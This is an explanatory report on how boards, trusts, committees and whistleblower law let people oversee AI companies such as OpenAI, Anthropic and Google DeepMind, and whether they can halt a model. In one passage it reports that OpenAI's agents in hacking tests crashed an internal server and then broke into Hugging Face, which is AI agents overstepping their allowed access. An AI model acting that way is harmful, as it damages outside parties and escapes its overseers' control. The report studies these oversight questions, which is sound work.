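Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The employee can also report a breach of the act itself. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, an employee can report that a company ignored its framework without proving that anyone was in danger.

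Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors "at least once each quarter", but they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. Directors should therefore hear about a complaint against the chief executive even if he would prefer them not to.

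The law lets the company decide who runs the channel. If it chooses lawyers who report to the chief executive, he may still learn of a complaint before the directors do. The timetable is also slow. A report made on 2 January might not reach directors until 31 March. By comparison, the Hugging Face intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua.

Anonymity is also harder to keep in small teams. If only six people know a test result, a report about it must have come from one of them or someone they told. The sender could reveal more if investigators ask follow-up questions during the monthly updates.

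If OpenAI Group is the developer under SB 53, the reports go to the Group's directors. Zico Kolter, an observer on that board, should be able to see them, but the law does not require anyone to send them to his Safety and Security Committee.

SB 53 also bans retaliation for reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A director probably counts as someone with authority over the employee, although the list does not mention directors. It does not include METR or Redwood Research either. Korbak and Balesni would therefore have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for internal warnings than if it fired them for talking to Greenblatt.

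An employee who sues has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Such a case could force OpenAI to produce evidence it has so far declined to discuss.

### Federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken. Whistleblowers could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and no employment agreement could waive those rights. The Senate bill went to committee, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it. In October 2026, Casar and his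 colleagues were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise.

Federal law could also weaken California's protections. According to Wiblin, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. The company later said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. If Congress removed those requirements, employees could no longer use SB 53 to report a company for violating them, even if the anonymous reporting channel remained.

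### Which channels get past the person accused?

The table assumes that an employee has a complaint about a senior executive.

| Channel | Who hears first | Does it reach directors? | Does it avoid the executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting line | The employee's manager | Only if every manager passes it on | No |
| OpenAI's hotline | Whoever handles it for the company | OpenAI's 2024 announcement did not promise this | Not guaranteed |
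| Direct message to a director | The director | Yes | At first |
| Anthropic's policy channel | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Through regular reports | Guaranteed only if the officer is the one accused |
| SB 53's internal channel | Whoever the company appoints | Yes, at least quarterly | The quarterly reports do, for an officer or director |
| California's attorney general | State officials | Only if officials or the company tell them | Yes, until officials contact the company |

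A direct message is the fastest way to reach a director, but directors usually have to question management to find out whether a complaint is true, and this can expose the person who complained. By Aschenbrenner's account, the directors he sent a memo to pressed management about security, as he had wanted, and within days management knew he had sent it.

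## Can OpenAI's safety committee halt a model?

Members of the Safety and Security Committee have the clearest authority of any OpenAI directors to act on a warning, because they can halt a model's release even if management wants to go ahead. In May 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. It is less clear what would happen if management refused, or whether the committee could stop a model still in training. The answers depend partly on documents that OpenAI has not published.

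### From an advisory group to a power of delay

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's return. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), its job was to make recommendations to the full board, the first within 90 days.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, had left earlier that month. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role on the committee might attract scrutiny, since he would help judge the safety procedures of the company he ran.

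Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Kolter followed later in the summer. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee in September. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The main change in the committee's authority was that it could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The board set out these powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which remains unpublished.

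### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out their conditions for agreeing.

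The committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds cover only a few catastrophic dangers, so a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health could meet all of them, and the committee could still halt its release. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI can no longer weaken those powers quietly, because the Foundation must give Bonta advance notice of any material change.

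The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group, so the memorandum requires the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI had to send Bonta the contract but has not made it public.

The exact wording of the contract could determine whether OpenAI can release a model when the committee has done nothing. OpenAI would have to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but not if the committee merely has a right to intervene. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or a substitute decides and the committee can step in. Kolter's testimony suggests that at least some models need the committee's approval, because he mentioned a "final review" by the committee and said that its requests for data before that review had delayed models.

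On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity.

This rule is stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. A director could still argue that an early release serves the mission because it funds useful research or keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The agreements also do not define "safety and security issues", so directors who treated a launch date as a purely commercial matter could weigh profit in the usual way.

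**Control of the Group's board.** The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. These rights come from the Foundation's Class N shares and last as long as it holds those shares. The Group normally needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that vote on directors, so selling stock to the public need not weaken this control. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares.

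**Information and resources.** Kolter may attend meetings of the Group's full board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. The Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee therefore has grounds to ask to try an unreleased model or to have engineers repeat a test, though those engineers would still be Altman's employees.

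### Who could enforce a halt?

If the committee ordered a halt and the Group released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue the Group for breaking the approval contract or replace its directors. But the Foundation's board would have to make that decision, and most of its members, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so they would be suing a company they direct or dismissing themselves.

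To reduce this conflict, the memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

Bonta can bring a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent. The only parties are Bonta, acting for the people of California, and the Foundation, so an employee or a company harmed by a model probably could not sue under the memorandum. It sets no fine for a breach. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit is based on other claims.

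He would also have to learn of a breach in time to act. Senior staff of the Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum requires no such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, whose members would know best whether management had ignored them.

Jennings has a separate basis for acting because, under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

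Experts disagreed about how much these terms would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. At the time, the public record supported Weissman. Kolter had just declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

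### Two formal requests for delay

Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there had been two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the court transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported the same statement about the two formal requests.

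Kolter's answer is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. It contradicts Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never restrained the business, unless the delays were trivial. They may have been, since nothing public shows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee might have waited two days for a test to finish or two months for engineers to fix a dangerous model. Kolter's answer also helped OpenAI defend itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

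Kolter said that management had not pushed back. Executives may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. As far as outsiders know, no chief executive has yet refused a request, so the committee's power remains untested against serious resistance. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra four months after Kolter's testimony, so his count of two can't include that model.

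The committee is less likely to provoke a revolt by delaying a launch than the directors were by dismissing Altman in 2023, because a delay is much easier for employees and investors to accept than a new chief executive.

OpenAI should disclose how often the committee intervenes, though it can reasonably withhold details about a model's dangers that could help people misuse it. The public learned the number of interventions only because a competitor took OpenAI to court. The memorandum requires the Group to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in those reports when and how the committee has used its authority.

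Lawyers from two advocacy groups assessed each of OpenAI's commitments in a 2026 review for Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the company's restructuring. They rated the committee's power to halt releases "compliant", which carries some weight because they were looking for failures. One of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, had been cautiously optimistic about the committee a year earlier.

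### Does its power reach training and internal use?

The committee oversees safety processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development would ordinarily include training and testing. The OpenAI Foundation also says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The committee therefore has a strong basis for examining how the company trains its models and for demanding changes.

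The committee's power to order a halt to a training run is less certain. On a narrow reading, "up to and including halting the release" describes the most the committee can do, so it could not stop training. On a broader reading, halting a release is only an example of a strong measure, and the committee's right to approve safety actions also covers training. The broader reading fits the word "development" better, but it depends on the contract and the 2024 resolution, and a chief executive who wanted to continue could rely on the narrow one.

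| Stage | What the published terms provide | Explicit power to stop? | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Oversight of safety practices in "development" | No | None |
| Internal deployment | Oversight of "deployment", which the terms do not define | No | None |
| Public release | Safeguards as a condition of release, or a halt | Yes | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |

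The difference matters because OpenAI's decisions about its hacking tests in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face did not involve a release. Its staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

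It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. After the damage was done, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

The committee also lacks a settled standard for judging the most dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the details of safeguards for "Critical" models to a later update. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in hacking before it had published that update. The company is introducing safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios. But until it finishes rewriting the framework, the directors have to judge safeguards that management is still devising.

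### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. According to its announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He could therefore question a test result in much more detail than most directors.

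Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps developers could take. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. The committee's own work is confidential, so outsiders mostly cannot verify it.

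His government job created a conflict of interest, because he could have evaluated OpenAI's models, or its competitors', while helping to govern the company. The Foundation announced that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work, so he can still take part in the committee's decisions about OpenAI. The government loses his help with testing models from any company.

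His arrival also changes how the committee could reach a majority for a halt. In late 2025, the three members other than Kolter all sat on both boards. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter needed two of them to support a halt. If those three are still members, Kolter and Christiano together now need only one of them.

The two attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. The appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, although even Not For Private Gain does not read it that way.

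OpenAI had added two other directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. They may therefore want early access to models whose release the Foundation is supposed to be able to stop.

### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive by September 2026. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so that may not be his full description of the nonprofit, but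 it fits poorly with an agreement that makes a nonprofit committee responsible for overseeing safety.

The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on OpenAI's safety teams, which the company has been reorganising. Kolter testified in May that about 200 people worked on safety, in groups that included a preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded that team in July, but the company denied it.

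The newspaper did not withdraw its story, but both sides describe a similar division of work, so the dispute may be mostly about the word "disbanded". According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job. If no single team now combines the findings on different risks, directors who want an overall assessment may have to ask for one.

Another body, the Mission Advisory Council, was among the recipients of the October letter from Korbak and colleagues, the dismissed safety researchers, who said that all the recipients "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". There seems to be no public description of the council's members, its powers or whom it reports to. The memorandum with California doesn't mention the council, so it has no role in enforcing those terms, and nothing suggests that it can stop a model.

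The committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly or made any other statement between the start of October and 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not announced a change in the committee's membership during that time either. The company has continued to publish on safety, and its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system announced on 9 November as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". The system could make an order to halt training easier to carry out, but OpenAI would still have to settle whether the committee may give one.

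## Can Anthropic's trust and board overrule its management?

Anthropic relies mainly on appointments to check its management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders, chooses most of the directors, who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has published no equivalent to the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release. To stop something that management wants to do, the trust needs a majority of directors to agree with it, and it has to keep its own powers until the dispute is over. The share offering of November 2026 made both conditions less certain.

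### A shareholder with no interest in profit

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' returns first because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors consider other people's interests, but it doesn't give those people any power over the directors. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of shareholder that votes on directors but doesn't gain from profit.

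Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it has a goal instead of beneficiaries. That goal is the same as Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but they describe no such right for the public. If the trustees did nothing about a dangerous but profitable model, the people entitled to sue them would mostly be those who gained from it. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act on the public's behalf.

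Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their successors. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but Morley and colleagues do not describe either having a veto.

The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, then head of RAND. Another original trustee, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the chair. Recent appointees come from other fields. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. The physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* also lists Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

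Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. They could use this right to get information that isn't in the risk reports and briefings the company sends them. For example, they could ask for the full records of a test, but they would have to know that the test had taken place. Anthropic can refuse requests for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense far greater than the benefit.

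### An empty seat

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. For some years the trust held fewer seats than it was entitled to. According to a summary by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the directors it chose first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan.

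The trust's appointees soon lost their majority when Jay Kreps, another director in one of the trust's seats, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model. The trustees could have removed this advantage by filling the seat, so they were at least partly responsible for the weakness.

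### What the offering changed

Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust and gave the founders no special share, as Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains. A later draft added the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general votes. Google and Amazon hold Class N stock, which generally has no vote, according to thezvi.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus provides that the voting weight of the founders' share adjusts at every vote, so Anthropic can issue more Class A stock without diluting it. A majority of the founders usually decides how to cast the share's votes, although some decisions need a larger majority.

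If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes.

The founders' share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes the share back 450 days later without paying for it. The share could therefore last about 18 months after the number fell below three.

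The trust would keep its seats, while Class A holders would elect the other directors. According to The Standard, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, making it harder for a hostile investor to replace the directors quickly. The trust would be much stronger without the founders' share. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the filing on thezvi, expects the founders to keep control until well after the period when Anthropic expects the most drastic changes in AI.

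### Who fills the seventh seat?

Reports differ on how many directors the trust controls. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up a majority of the board. Some reports take this to mean that the trust freely appoints four of the seven. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more detailed account, in which the trust elects three directors on its own and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

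The more detailed account is probably right. It would explain the word "generally" in the filing, and Mowshowitz also noticed that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others. If so, the two versions are compatible, because the trust has four seats but can freely choose who fills only three of them.

The condition matters because whoever controls the nominating committee can block any candidate for the seat that could decide a divided vote. Anthropic used its "controlled company" exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, and HeadTopics reports that the founders are likely to control it. Without the exemption, independent directors, possibly the trust's own appointees, would hold that veto.

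Once appointed, the seventh director would be hard for either side to remove, which could make that person unusually independent. But the seat could stay empty if the trust and the committee failed to agree. An empty seat would favour management if the chief executive could still break ties, but it is unclear whether that rule remained in force after the offering.

### Counting the votes

The trust can replace any of its three unconditional directors without anyone else's approval. The founders have similar power over the three directors whom shareholders elect, since four founders can usually direct 50.1% of the vote.

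Neither group can dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them with people who would.

If all seven directors vote, dismissal takes four votes, so the trust's three directors need the seventh director's vote. If the seventh seat is empty, three votes out of six are not enough. The three could then win three to two if Dario Amodei stayed out of the meeting because of his conflict of interest, but they could not count on that.

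Even a successful dismissal might not last. Morley and colleagues describe a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was designed to rise over time, and reports before the offering put it at 85%. The charter at the time contained no such rule and required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, so loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

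The seven founders have 50.1% of general votes through Class F. They also own about 22% of the Class A stock, which gives them another 11% of the vote, for a total of 61%. If the old 85% threshold applied to general votes, outside investors could not end the trust by themselves, because they have only 39%. To end it, the founders would need another 24 percentage points, or about 61% of the votes that outsiders hold.

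The final terms may be easier for insiders to meet. Libnanews reports only that changing the Class T arrangement has its own conditions, but Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee with a very large pledge has much more voting power than a recent recruit. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check are a greater threat to its authority than outside investors are.

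| Decision | Who makes it after the offering | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one of the trust's three unconditional directors | The trust | A decision by the trustees |
| Fill the seventh seat or remove its holder | The trust and the nominating committee | Agreement between them |
| Replace one of the other three directors | Shareholders | Usually the votes of four founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Four votes if all seven directors vote |
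| Overrule the trust | Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Support from both; before the offering, reportedly 85% of shareholders' votes |

OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to resign. At Anthropic, employees who wanted a dismissed chief executive back could also have a formal vote. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said soon after Altman's return that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

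### The case for letting investors end the trust

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that Anthropic's structure is workable because a supermajority of its investors can terminate the trust. Like OpenAI, Anthropic puts a body devoted to a mission in control of a business that needs investors' money. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried considers Anthropic's model better because of the investors' power to end the trust, though he doesn't think it has resolved the tension between the mission and the need for investors' money.

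A trust with no stake in profits can impose enormous losses on investors. If they could never remove it, they would have to trust its judgement indefinitely, even under trustees they had never heard of. They might refuse to invest, pay less for the shares or look for ways around the trust. A right to end the trust by an overwhelming vote limits what investors can lose, and the high threshold prevents them from using that right in every disagreement.

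Fried compares these arrangements with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever owned the business but could not simply dismiss that board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and the board sued. Unilever and the board each had real powers, but they had not agreed on a way to end the arrangement if they fell out.

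The comparison helps explain what investors fear, but an ice-cream boycott mostly affects the company and its customers, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who have no connection with Anthropic. Shareholders are also most likely to reach a supermajority after the trust has cost them a lot of money, as it could by withholding a dangerous model. AI Lab Watch, a website that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, had earlier criticised this supermajority power, objecting that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

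Fried was also analysing an earlier structure. Fortune published its account on 1 June 2026, the day Anthropic confidentially filed for its offering, and the first draft had no founders' share. If ending the trust now requires the founders' support, investors have lost the power to end it on their own, which Fried thought so important. They still bought about $94 billion of stock. Perhaps they trusted the founders to protect their returns, or cared more about Anthropic's growth than its governance.

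### Are the founders and trustees the right people?

The founders can outvote the trust on general matters and on the directors whom shareholders elect, as critics say, but not on the trust's own seats, because the founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections. Mowshowitz's argument is more serious because it concerns the power to overrule the trust itself.

Anthropic defends the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. This defense has some merit, because the Class F share would help the founders resist if public investors wanted Anthropic to release a model that the founders thought too dangerous. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make a higher share price less important to them personally. But the arrangement relies on the founders being the careful ones, and it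 does much less to restrain them if they become convinced that Anthropic must move faster to stay ahead.

Public benefit status gives them plenty of room to make that case. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts said the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps thought the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

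The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointments support him. Bernanke understands financial crises and Stubbs understands experimental science, but neither is known for work on AI safety, whereas Christiano was when he became one of the first trustees. Anthropic says it chooses trustees for expertise across a wide range of areas.

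Trustees can choose directors without knowing how to run a capability evaluation, and someone who has led a central bank may be better than most AI researchers at standing up to powerful people. But the trustees must also approve risk reports that rely on comparisons with rivals, as well as the outside organisations that review such reports. They may struggle to notice a weak test or a missing result without at least one colleague who knows the field well.

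### Does management need the board's permission?

No published Anthropic document appears to require the board's approval before the company trains or releases a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the decision to management, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause training when safeguards fall behind. The board and trust must approve some risk reports, but this requirement depends on how the company justifies going ahead, so it does not cover every dangerous model.

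The charter in force before the offering required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene, but it does not give them a veto. The rule may not have covered an ordinary release, which gives customers access to a model without transferring it. The trustees reportedly had some part in the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that they can influence decisions without a formal right to make them.

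A majority of the directors could themselves pass a resolution requiring the board's consent for every training run above a certain size, or for the internal use of any model with dangerous capabilities. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said its board could weigh public harm against profit when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. Without a standing approval rule, management can carry out a plan unless the directors learn of it and object in time.

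An attempt to overrule management would most naturally start with the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills, although loops inferred this in Liddell's case because the announcement of his appointment did not say who chose him. The trust can therefore give people it selected close access to the evidence, and replace them if they ignore it. But the committee has no publicly known power to halt a model, and its members would need two more votes on a full board to order a halt.

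## What oversight is possible where a founder or parent company has control?

Anthropic's founders can't remove directors chosen by the trust. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders have enough votes to replace the whole board, and no outside body protects a director's seat. Independent directors at those companies can still ask questions and object, but can't expect to win a long dispute with the founders.

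### What a majority holder changes

When ownership is widely spread, directors who overrule a chief executive can defend their decision to the other shareholders at the next election. A chief executive who holds most of the votes decides that election himself. A board might maintain a six-week pause against his wishes if the company's rules prevent him from replacing directors quickly, but it could not maintain a two-year pause. Directors can also resign publicly, which may embarrass a founder but doesn't stop the research.

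Control can also make restraint easier. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, employees and investors forced them to take him back. Mark Zuckerberg could cancel a training run at Meta, and the other shareholders could not vote him out for it.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who both sit on Alphabet's board, control the company only if they vote together. Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% before the June 2026 shareholder meeting, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Together they can replace any director, but if they disagreed about an AI project, the other shareholders would decide between them.

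### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to its founders' request for an ethics board to oversee their technology. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, described a contract that would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. The companies did not publish the contract or the names of the board's members. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council, set up as part of the sale, that met only once. Musk was a member and reportedly thought it was worthless.

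DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure like those some nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders had already sold the company, so they could no longer refuse a deal that lacked the protections they wanted. An ethics board with a contract might have restrained Google, but only if someone outside the company could enforce the contract.

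Google also tried an outside council, which failed much faster. In March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight experts who would meet four times that year and could only give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council in early April, before its first meeting.

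DeepMind has since moved further into Google's management. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. A unit's chairman does not have the authority of a company's board. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

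### Who reviews Google's models now

Staff make the decisions about individual models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two other groups. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council.

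A fourth group, the AGI Futures Council, includes Google's senior managers and some of Alphabet's directors. It makes recommendations to the board and management about the long-term risks and opportunities of AGI. Google does not name the directors, so they could be independent, or they could be Pichai and the two founders, who are also on the board.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches one, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model. The framework doesn't identify this body. A member of the research organisation GovAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the framework also doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

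The framework requires less for internal use than for release. If a model becomes good enough at hacking to cross the threshold for cyberattacks, Google must protect its weights from theft, but it needs safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, not for "internal deployment or further development". The rules for models that could automate AI research are stricter and also cover high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large-scale internal use of such models can itself be dangerous. Even these rules don't require those safeguards while training continues.

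### What Alphabet's board does

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, so the Audit and Compliance Committee is no longer the main body overseeing AI risk. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the new committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". It met once in 2025, while the Audit Committee, which has the same three members, met thirteen times.

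The committee is formally entitled to full access to the company's records, facilities and employees, and to hire outside advisers without management's consent. It could therefore pay an independent laboratory to test an unreleased model, but there is no public evidence that it has.

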